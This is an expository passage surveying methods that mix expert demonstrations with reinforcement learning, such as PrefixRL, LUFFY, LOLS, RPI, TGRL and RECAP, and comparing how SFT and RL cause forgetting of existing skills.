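Prefixes are especially helpful when they contain the key idea. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included that idea, then jumped. Setlur and colleagues prove that prefixes don't change which policy is best, as long as they come from correct solutions that a single policy the model can represent could write. They also construct tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially many attempts and PrefixRL does not.

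Training only with prefixes also helped the model solve the original problem without one, which it must eventually do. This effect was slower when all the prefixes were very long. On one problem, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions initially used a theorem that appeared in many of the prefixes. During training it used this theorem less and less and turned to another that had appeared in under 2 per cent of its solutions, so it did not simply memorise the openings it was given.

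In the main test, the Llama model had failed all 512 attempts at each of the 1,000 training problems. With equal computation, including the search for correct solutions, PrefixRL's solve rate on these problems was over 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Its single-attempt success rate (pass@1) reached 61.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition. Prefixes written by a model from another family worked about as well as the model's own.

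Demonstrations can also guide a learner's experiments without appearing in its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (Dong, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven simulated robot tasks that rewarded only success. Reinforcement learning set the robot's average action, and the demonstrations set the random variation around it. If the demonstrator lifted a hand much higher than the robot did in some state, the robot tried a wider range of heights there. This variation shrank over time or stopped once the robot succeeded often enough, so it didn't hold back a learner that had overtaken its demonstrator. The method matched or beat the alternatives on every task and did up to two or three times as well on the hardest, although each result averages only three runs.

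### Placing an expert's solution among the learner's own

In LUFFY, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), each GRPO group contains one correct solution by the expert, DeepSeek-R1, and seven attempts by the learner. The table shows the advantages depending on how many of the learner's attempts succeed. The last two columns omit the division by the standard deviation, as Yan and colleagues did in their experiments.

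| Learner's successes out of 7 | Each correct solution, including the expert's | Each failure | Correct, undivided | Failure, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

If the learner fails every time, the expert's solution is the only text that training makes more likely, just as a lucky success by the learner would have been. If the learner succeeds three times, the expert's solution is one of four that training reinforces, and each gets a smaller advantage. If the learner always succeeds, the expert's solution has no influence. The trainer doesn't have to decide when to stop imitating, because the shift from the expert's solutions to the learner's own attempts happens separately for each problem.

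But GRPO assumes that the learner wrote the solutions. The standard correction for text from another source is an importance weight, the learner's probability for each token divided by the expert's. Computing it requires the expert's probabilities, and the two models may split text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues avoid both problems by setting the expert's probability to 1, which would be correct only if the expert always wrote that text. The weight is then the learner's probability, π.

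This creates a new problem. The update changes a token's raw score in proportion to π(1 − π), so the scores of tokens the learner rarely writes barely change, even though those tokens may contain the idea it lacks. Yan and colleagues therefore replace π with π/(π + 0.1), which they call *policy shaping*. The table compares the update's strength for an advantage of 1.

| Learner's probability for the expert's token | No weight, as in SFT | Importance weight | With policy shaping |
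|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Without a weight, the rarest tokens dominate the update, and the learner may copy the expert too rigidly. Using only the importance weight mostly reinforces what the learner would have written anyway. In the experiments, a learner trained this way improved quickly, then levelled off and ended up no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Shaping strengthens the update for rare tokens but keeps it weaker than in SFT.

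With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, 4.6 points more than reinforcement learning on the learner's attempts alone. Adding an SFT loss to reinforcement learning gave 40.1. LUFFY's advantage was clearest with Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of problems, where the reward from ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed to zero while LUFFY's kept rising.

LUFFY also scored higher than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which scored 48.2, but Limozin and colleagues traced that result largely to faulty software. Training programs often split a batch of examples into parts and add up the updates from each, but a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made some set-ups use only the first part. Fixing this and a smaller bug raised SFT's average score from 48.3 to 54.0 on a similar set of tests.

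With working software, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on the six benchmarks, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0. LUFFY averaged 46.3 when Limozin and colleagues ran it themselves. Shortening the reinforcement-learning stage from 500 steps to 50 still gave an average of 55.6 and used about 55 per cent of LUFFY's computation. LUFFY's figure comes from a single run, but the difference is far larger than the variation between repeated runs of the other methods.

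The smaller bug was also in LUFFY's reinforcement-learning code, and Limozin and colleagues fixed it before running LUFFY. The DeepSpeed bug affected only the SFT stage, so it doesn't explain LUFFY's 4.6-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning. But that baseline used no demonstrations, and a trainer with 46,000 of them can run SFT first. Limozin and colleagues leave open whether LUFFY would add anything after correctly implemented SFT.

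Setlur and colleagues also compared PrefixRL with LUFFY. PrefixRL scored more than ten percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems, both with a single attempt and with up to 64. However, both methods used the learner's own correct solutions, so LUFFY had no stronger expert to learn from. Neither study compared PrefixRL with SFT on a large set of expert solutions. For now, starting with SFT is safer when there are many good demonstrations, and prefixes are more promising when there are only a few.

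### Weighting demonstrations by the learner's success rate

In LUFFY, if the learner succeeds in k of its seven attempts, the expert's solution gets an undivided advantage of (7 − k)/8, which is seven eighths of the learner's failure rate. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the failure rate to weight ordinary SFT. The current model writes two solutions to each problem, and the demonstration gets a weight of 1 if both are wrong, 0.5 if one is wrong and 0 if both are right. The model never trains on its own solutions.

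The method did better than plain SFT overall, but its results against GRPO were mixed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 79.0 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76.4 for SFT and 71.4 for GRPO. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it scored 24.2 per cent, the same as SFT, while GRPO scored 36.2. Random weights with the same average did worse, so the gain didn't come just from smaller updates. Eight attempts per problem brought little improvement over two.

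This method saves effort on problems the learner has mastered, but if the learner always fails, all the weights are 1 and the method is identical to SFT. The training questions were multiple-choice, and with four options, lucky guesses reduce the weight of the demonstrations the learner needs most by about a quarter. Others use the success rate to choose between training methods. HPT, for example, applies SFT to a problem if every attempt fails, and GRPO otherwise.

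Weighting by success rate gives every token in a demonstration the same weight, but some tokens carry much more information than others. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, measure how much easier each token becomes to predict once the model sees the problem. If seeing the problem raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability) falls by 85 per cent, and the token gets a high score. A token that the model could already predict from the previous tokens scores close to zero.

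This beat plain SFT in mathematics and programming. But a token that is equally improbable with and without the problem in context also scores zero, and it might express the unfamiliar idea the learner needs. Improbability alone is therefore a poor reason for a learner that rarely succeeds to ignore part of a demonstration.

### Can practice create new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training doesn't let a learner reach every ability by practising on its own, which makes these methods more important. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an answer key or a test suite. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

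Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. With one attempt per problem it solves two on average, and with 256 it solves nearly all of them. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so it scores 60 per cent with either one attempt or 256.

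In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because the pattern also appeared in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems the base models solved.

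The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions of the model trained with reinforcement learning, although this check covered only two problems. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

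*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from a model's own rollouts can't progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But language models normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so a correct answer is seldom strictly impossible. How long the first success takes matters more. At a success rate of one in a million, it takes an average of 125,000 groups of eight attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe this limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

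*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to too much training on problems the model can already solve, which can hide progress on other problems. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. When the model trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower it.

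This is good evidence that narrowing isn't inevitable, but it doesn't prove that the model gained abilities it had completely lacked. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. At a success rate of 1 in 50, eight attempts all fail 85 per cent of the time.

Rare successes can also become common without the model learning any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at simple sub-tasks it can already do, and that these combine into longer solutions that the base model didn't produce. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution 35 per cent of the time. It can now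 do something it practically couldn't do before, though whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

Studies of models' internal activity don't settle the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two findings are compatible, since training could build some features and leave others unchanged.

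Yue and colleagues' results are therefore better read as a description of common training practice in 2025 than as a limit on what training can achieve. PrefixRL supports this reading. It trained on hard problems and reused the learner's own rare successes, and as a result its lead over other methods on AIME 2025 grew from 18 points with 8 attempts to 28 points with 64. If a model improves at pass@1 but declines at pass@256, its trainer can try the same approach by replacing problems the model already solves with harder ones and adding prefixes to those where all its attempts fail.

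## Choosing between expert and learner state by state

A learner that sometimes succeeds may already be better than its expert in some states and worse in others. If a verifier scores finished attempts reliably, a trainer can compare the two by having each finish the task from the same state. LUFFY shifts trust from the expert to the learner one problem at a time, but a trainer can also choose between them at each step of an attempt.

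### Letting the expert finish

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, explain how this can go wrong for a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always advises going straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately therefore agrees with the expert at almost every step.

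Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, judges actions by their results. Each rollout goes as follows:

1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries an action there.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. The trainer records the total cost from the tried action to the end.

The learner then trains on all the recorded costs to choose the action with the lowest cost in each state. Driving off the cliff gets a very high cost because even the expert can't recover from it. These costs provide the information that OVI has to infer from the expert's choice of actions. With enough rounds, the learner's added cost is at most Tε, where ε is the average extra cost of its actions if the expert takes over after each one. This bound doesn't need DAgger's factor u because ε already reflects how much harm each error does.

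However, the expert's results are misleading if the learner can't drive as well as the expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert takes 10 minutes on the narrow road, and both the expert and the learner take 20 on the safe one. On the narrow road, the learner falls off half the time and otherwise takes 10 minutes. If a fall counts as 100 minutes, the learner averages 55 minutes on that road. AggreVaTe still favours it, because it compares only the expert's times.

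### Who leads in and who finishes

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) address this problem in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. They designed their method, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence one by one, where each choice can affect later ones. For every position in a training sentence, LOLS does the following:

1. The learner makes all the choices before that position.
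2. The software tries each possible action there.
3. After each action, either the expert or the learner finishes the sentence. The expert does so with probability β.
4. The cost of an action is its final loss minus the lowest final loss among the actions tried.

The learner then updates its policy to prefer the actions that did better in the rollouts. In the driving example with β = 0.5, the narrow road takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 55 = 32.5 minutes and the safe road takes 20, so the learner chooses the safe road. It would go back to the narrow road if the expert finished more than about 78 per cent of the rollouts.

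Chang and colleagues analysed every combination of who leads into a state and who finishes from it.

| Who leads in | Expert finishes | Expert or learner finishes, at random | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | can fail although training appears to succeed | can fail although training appears to succeed | can fail although training appears to succeed |
| Learner | can miss large improvements if the expert is suboptimal | works well (LOLS) | ordinary reinforcement learning, without the expert's help |

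Leading in with the expert fails for the same reason cloning can, because the learner doesn't practise in the states its own choices lead to. Suppose a learner driving a car has to choose the left-hand or right-hand road at a junction, and then an exit. The expert always takes the left-hand road but also knows the correct exit on the right-hand one. When the learner tries each road at the junction, the expert finishes both trips successfully, so both roads get a cost of zero. But the expert never leads in along the right-hand road, so the learner never compares the exits there. The learner may then choose that road, which seemed just as good, and have to guess the exit.

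Letting the learner finish doesn't solve this. If the two roads look identical to the learner, it takes the right-hand one half the time whatever their costs, and it still hasn't been trained on the exits. When the learner leads in, it goes down the right-hand road itself, so the software can compare the exits.

Finishing rollouts only with the expert causes a different problem if the expert is suboptimal. Suppose a courier chooses a road and then a gate, with the losses below. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows Chang and colleagues' example.

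| | Front gate | Back gate |
|---|---|---|
| Northern road | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Southern road | 1.01 | 0 |

The expert always uses the front gate. If the expert finishes every trip, the northern road looks slightly better, so the learner takes it. There it finds that the back gate is slightly better than the front one, and it ends up with a loss of 0.99. The gates look the same from both roads, so it would also use the back gate after the southern road. Changing only its road would therefore reduce its loss to zero, but it can't learn this from trips that the expert finishes. If the learner finishes half the trips, the average loss is about 0.5 on the southern road and about 1 on the northern road, so the learner switches to the southern road.

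A policy is *locally optimal* if changing any one of its decisions wouldn't improve it. The guarantee for LOLS combines this idea with a comparison to the expert:

β · [J(learner) − J(expert)] + (1 − β) · G ≤ Tδ,

where J is the expected loss, G is the sum over all steps of what the learner could gain by changing its decision at that step alone, and δ measures the remaining training error. If δ is small, the learner either does about as well as the expert and is nearly locally optimal, or does much better than the expert. In the second case, the first term is negative, so G can still be large.

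More training doesn't always reduce δ to zero, because the best action may depend on whether the expert or the learner finishes the rollout, and the learner has to choose before knowing which. Reaching a locally optimal policy can also be slow. Chang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of single-decision changes needed grows like 2^T, where T is the number of decisions. For 20 decisions, that is about a million changes.

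They tested the combinations on dependency parsing, the task of working out which other word each word in a sentence depends on. The table shows the percentage of words the learner attached correctly, with β = 0.5 for LOLS.

| Quality of the expert | Expert leads in and finishes | Learner leads in, expert finishes | LOLS | Learner leads in and finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
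| Suboptimal | 83.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary choices | 68.7 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

LOLS lost almost nothing when the expert was optimal and did best when the expert was suboptimal. Its lead over the learner alone in the last row is puzzling, because a learner can't learn anything useful from an expert that chooses arbitrarily. An optimal expert made a bigger difference in a second task, labelling words by part of speech, where accuracy was 95.6 per cent when the expert finished and 94.1 per cent with LOLS. If the expert is known to be excellent and the learner can do what it does, it is better to let the expert finish every time.

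### Adding the learner to the list of experts

LOLS gives the expert the same chance of finishing in every state, even where one of the two is obviously better. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) estimate who is better in each state. Their method, Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), can use several experts and adds the current learner to the list. It then takes the highest value:

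f⁺(s) = max( V₁(s), …, V_K(s), V_learner(s) ),

where V₁ to V_K are the values of state s under the K experts' policies. Earlier methods took the maximum over the experts alone, so the learner went on imitating the best of them even in states where it was already better.

RPI uses f⁺ to judge each action the learner takes:

A⁺(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ f⁺(s′) ] − f⁺(s),

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and that in the current state the expert's value is 0.6 and the learner's is 0.4. The learner takes an action that leads to a state where the expert's value is 0.5 and its own is 0.45. Judged by its own values, it has gained 0.05. But f⁺ has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, so A⁺ is −0.1 and training makes the action less likely.

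RPI therefore imitates experts only loosely. It rewards the learner for reaching states from which the best available policy would do well, but does not require the learner to copy that policy's actions. In states where the learner's own policy has the highest value, the formula no longer includes the experts, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

In practice, RPI has to estimate the values. Each round goes as follows:

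1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. The software gives each expert a score equal to its estimated value plus the uncertainty of that estimate. The learner's score is its estimated value minus the uncertainty.
3. The policy with the highest score finishes the attempt, and the software uses the result to improve the estimate of that policy's value.
4. The learner makes a complete attempt by itself, which improves the estimate of its own value.
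5. The software calculates the advantages for this attempt and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Five separately trained networks estimate each value, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. If the estimates are 0.60 ± 0.10 for the expert and 0.65 ± 0.05 for the learner, the expert scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and the learner scores 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, so the expert finishes even though the learner's estimate is higher. The software therefore keeps testing promising experts until the learner is clearly ahead. When it calculates f⁺, it ignores the uncertainty unless the highest estimate is very unreliable, in which case it uses the learner's value.

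Liu and colleagues tested RPI on eight simulated control tasks, such as walking, swinging up a pendulum and closing a window. Each task had three experts, policies saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. RPI achieved a higher return on all eight than pure reinforcement learning, pure imitation, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and two methods that took the maximum over the experts alone. Imitation learned faster when rewards were sparse but soon levelled off. When rewards were frequent, reinforcement learning usually overtook it.

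Other tests suggest that choosing by state contributed to RPI's success. On a pole-balancing task, its return was 645 with all three experts and below 600 with any one of them. On the pendulum task, it relied only on the experts at first and then increasingly on the learner. But these experts were programs that could easily take over in any state, whereas a human expert would have to spend time on each comparison.

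### How many rollouts a comparison takes

Suppose that, from a given state, the learner would succeed 70 per cent of the time and the expert 60 per cent. If each finishes the task n times, the standard error of the difference between their observed success rates is

√( 0.7 · 0.3/n + 0.6 · 0.4/n ) = √( 0.45/n ).

For the true gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.45 / 0.1² = 180. Comparing the two policies in this one state therefore takes 360 rollouts, and even then the observed gap would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. With only 20 rollouts per policy, the expert would appear better about one time in five. If the learner's true success rate were 65 per cent, the comparison would need about 750 rollouts per policy.

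Noise also makes the maximum in RPI's formula too high on average. Suppose three experts and the learner all have a true success rate of 0.6. After 20 rollouts each, the highest of the four observed rates will average about 0.71. RPI would then compare the learner's actions with a standard that none of the policies can reach.

Few trainers can run hundreds of rollouts per state, and a robot may never get exactly the same camera image twice. RPI's networks therefore combine results from similar states. This reduces noise, but it can hide a real difference if the network treats an easy state and a hard one as similar. More rollouts don't help if the verifier is biased toward one of the two policies.

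### One level of trust for the whole task

Another way to reduce noise is to make one comparison for the whole task. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) do this in *TGRL* by training two learners. The main learner maximises its reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, while the other learns from rewards alone. The weight of the penalty is α/(1 + λ), where α is its upper limit and λ changes during training:

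λ_new = λ_old − μ · [ J(main learner) − J(reward-only learner) ].

Here J is again the expected total reward, and μ sets the size of the change. If the main learner earns more reward than the reward-only learner, λ falls and the teacher's weight rises. For example, with α = 1, lowering λ from 3 to 1 raises the weight from 0.25 to 0.5. If the main learner earns less, the weight falls.

TGRL measures whether the teaching helps, not how well the teacher performs. The difference matters in a maze used by Shenfeld and colleagues, which resembles the example of the guide and the sign. The learner can press a button to find out which of two branches leads to the goal, but the teacher already knows and walks past the button. The teacher can also reach the goal from anywhere in the maze, so letting it finish the learner's attempts wouldn't show that the button is useful.

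The maze also shows how deciding state by state can fail. ADVISOR, the method from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, relies on rewards in states where a cloned policy can't match the teacher. In the maze, the cloned policy matches the teacher perfectly until the path divides, and by then it has already passed the button. ADVISOR did no better than pure imitation, while TGRL solved the task.

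In a harder test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position using only touch and joint sensing. The teacher, which also had the pen's position and speed, succeeded in 78 per cent of trials. Imitation alone reached 54 per cent, reinforcement learning alone 47 per cent and TGRL 73 per cent. TGRL can also surpass a weak teacher. With a teacher that succeeded 40 per cent of the time, its learner always solved the maze and crossed a field of lava 65 per cent of the time, a task that reinforcement learning alone never solved. But comparing against a reward-only learner is of little use if that learner learns nothing, because almost any teacher then appears to help.

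In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid training a second learner. They divide each attempt into blocks of 100 steps and toss a weighted coin before each block to decide whether the expert or the learner acts. The toss doesn't depend on the state, so the expert and the learner start their blocks from the same mix of states and can be compared fairly. If the expert's blocks go better than the learner's by more than a set margin, the software raises the expert's share of blocks. Otherwise, it lowers that share. During the expert's blocks, the learner also trains to imitate the expert.

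The margin ensures that the expert eventually withdraws. Without it, nothing pushes the expert's share down once the learner and expert are equally good, and the expert still had some control at the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks.

Comparing blocks of steps reduces noise. The effect of a single action depends mostly on what happens next, so comparing individual steps gave almost no information about which policy was better. Longer blocks make each comparison clearer but leave fewer comparisons. In these tests, the best length was roughly 75 to 300 steps.

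On the control tasks, the method took a median of 4.8 million steps to reach 75 per cent of the best final score, compared with 10.1 million for reinforcement learning without an expert. On nine grid puzzles, cloning followed by reinforcement learning was faster than the method, with a median of 4.3 million steps compared with 7.8 million, but it failed on three of the puzzles.

Even an expert that never succeeds can be useful. In another test, the learner had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The expert planned a route without allowing for the slipping and never reached the goal, while reinforcement learning alone never left the start. With the expert's help, the learner reached the goal in 98.5 per cent of attempts. The expert would get no credit if judged only by how often it finished the task from the start, but its blocks took the learner further along the route.

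Both methods give the expert the same weight or share in every state, so neither can rely on the expert only at junctions. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that future work could make the weight depend on the state.

### Where the choice matters

A trainer can save rollouts by comparing the expert and learner only in states where the choice of action has a large effect. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) call these *critical states*. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach the door, but only a few actions will get it through the doorway. On a path along a cliff edge, every state is critical. Formally, a state isn't critical if a large set of actions have values within ε/H of the best, where ε is a small tolerance and H is the horizon.

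Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the scores in a fixed data set without new rollouts. Comparing the two on the same data measures how much the scores help, separately from the benefit of new rollouts. Since an offline learner can't try actions to see their results, it has to be cautious about actions that are rare in the data.

If the demonstrations are perfect and the task has no special structure, the scores don't improve the worst-case guarantee, because they don't help in states the data don't cover. In theory, offline reinforcement learning has an advantage when rewards are sparse, so that the total doesn't grow with task length, and an attempt contains only about one critical state on average. The scores then help the learner find a good enough action in the other states, whereas cloning trains it to reproduce the expert's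 exact choices even where they hardly matter.

Imperfect experts can increase this advantage. If noisy demonstrations cover the states along a good route well enough, the bound on the loss from offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the horizon, while the bound for cloning perfect demonstrations grows in proportion to the horizon. Going from 100 steps to 400 therefore doubles the bound for offline reinforcement learning and quadruples the bound for cloning.

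The experiments with simulated robot arms show a large benefit from noisy data. The table gives success rates as percentages, with equal amounts of expert and noisy data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
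| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

On the first task, using the scores of the expert's demonstrations added 9 percentage points, and replacing those demonstrations with noisy ones added another 62. The noisy data included failed attempts, which the learner could tell apart from the successes by their scores.

Offline reinforcement learning needed careful tuning to get the results on expert data. Without it, the method succeeded on 12.3 per cent of attempts at the first task, slightly fewer than cloning. Cloning still beat the tuned method on human demonstrations of opening a door, by 86.3 to 79.1 per cent. A trainer with only good demonstrations should therefore try cloning first. Scores are more useful when the data also contain mistakes.

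### Labelling a robot's actions as good or bad

A robot's own attempts are full of mistakes, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence points out that training a robot to copy everything it did before would teach it to repeat them. *π∗0.6*, by the company's researchers Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), presents a way around this called RECAP. The method trains a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, using human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who take over when the robot goes wrong.

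People mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second model then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the software uses its predictions to judge the robot's actions. Suppose the model predicts 400 remaining steps while the robot is folding a shirt. If it predicts 320 after 50 more steps, the robot has saved 30 steps, so the advantage of its actions is +30. If it instead predicts 420 because the robot has crumpled the shirt, the advantage is −70.

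Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The robot model trains on all the actions by ordinary supervised learning, with the label as part of its input. When the robot does the task, the software always supplies the positive label. This method uses bad attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

RECAP evaluates the robot's actions against a predicted number of remaining steps, which reflects a mixture of human behaviour and earlier versions of the robot. It doesn't estimate whether the person or the robot is better in each state. The exception is human corrections, which always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people always correct the robot well. They also note that taking over is disruptive, corrections vary in quality, and corrections can't improve subtle things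 such as overall speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

Adding the robot's attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. The robot also often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but after two rounds of practice of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

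Some of the improvement over the earlier model must come from having more data. But two other reinforcement learning methods did much worse with the same data on the T-shirt task, so the labels probably helped too. The system still needs people to score attempts, make corrections and reset the equipment. It also explores little, since it relies on chance variation in its own behaviour and on human corrections to find new solutions.

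Physical Intelligence has since extended this work in two projects. In March 2026, it presented a faster form of reinforcement learning for precise movements, in which the robot learns while it practises instead of between rounds. A month later, it presented *π0.7* (2026), a general model that matches specialised models on a wide range of tasks. The model also got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot, which suggests that some skills may not need fresh practice on every machine.

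## What each source does to skills the model already has

Training a language model on a new task can weaken skills it already has, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts usually causes much less forgetting than SFT on demonstrations. The model's score on the new task doesn't show these losses. Two versions of a model can learn to call software tools equally well, although one has lost far more of its ability to write code, answer medical questions and refuse dangerous requests.

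### Equal scores, unequal losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained one group of models with SFT and another on the same prompts with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Gentle training protects old skills but also teaches less, so comparing one run of each method would have been unfair. The comparison therefore used dozens of models trained with different settings and, at each level of success on the new task, focused on those that had kept the most ability on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly moved with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry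 questions.

Part of such a fall can be superficial, for example if a model still gets the answers right but writes them in the wrong format. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56.

### Distance from the starting model

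Forgetting closely followed KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task. This is useful because trainers have those prompts but rarely have data for everything the model could do before.

The best evidence comes from a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. Further training taught it to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. The divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in its weights or internal activity explained at most 58 per cent. In the language models, the divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

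Demonstrations did no more harm than RL when they were close enough to the starting model's own outputs. For the digit task, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change to the model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL.

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain why it changes the model less: the model writes its own examples, and training makes wrong answers less likely. The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of the two.

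| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The source of the answers made the difference, and the use of wrong answers did not.

### Why a model's own answers lead to a nearby policy

Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which A and B are right and C is wrong. The starting model gives A 45 per cent of the time, B 5 per cent and C 50 per cent. In 100 attempts, it produces about 45 As and 5 Bs that pass the verifier. A model that learns to reproduce these 50 answers gives A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent.

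| Training data | A | B | C | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The model's own correct answers | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Demonstrations of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Demonstrations of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

All three trained models are always right. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, among always-right policies, the one that keeps the model's own correct answers in their original proportions has the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). Giving up C adds ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 to this KL, whatever replaces it. Training on demonstrations of B adds another 2.30 because the model also has to give up A, which was never wrong. SFT fits the demonstrations even when a correct policy closer to π₀ exists.

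Repeated policy-gradient updates also provably reach the nearest policy, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't fully meet. In practice, these updates often make the more common answer even more likely. If A took all the probability, the divergence would still be only 0.80.

The table uses KL(π ‖ π₀) instead of the forgetting result's KL(π₀ ‖ π), because the latter is infinite once C has zero probability. If each abandoned answer keeps a probability of 1 per cent, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is about 1.6 for the model's own answers and 3.5 for demonstrations of B, so the two sources rank in the same order as in the table. Nobody has yet explained why a large shift on one task should damage performance on others.

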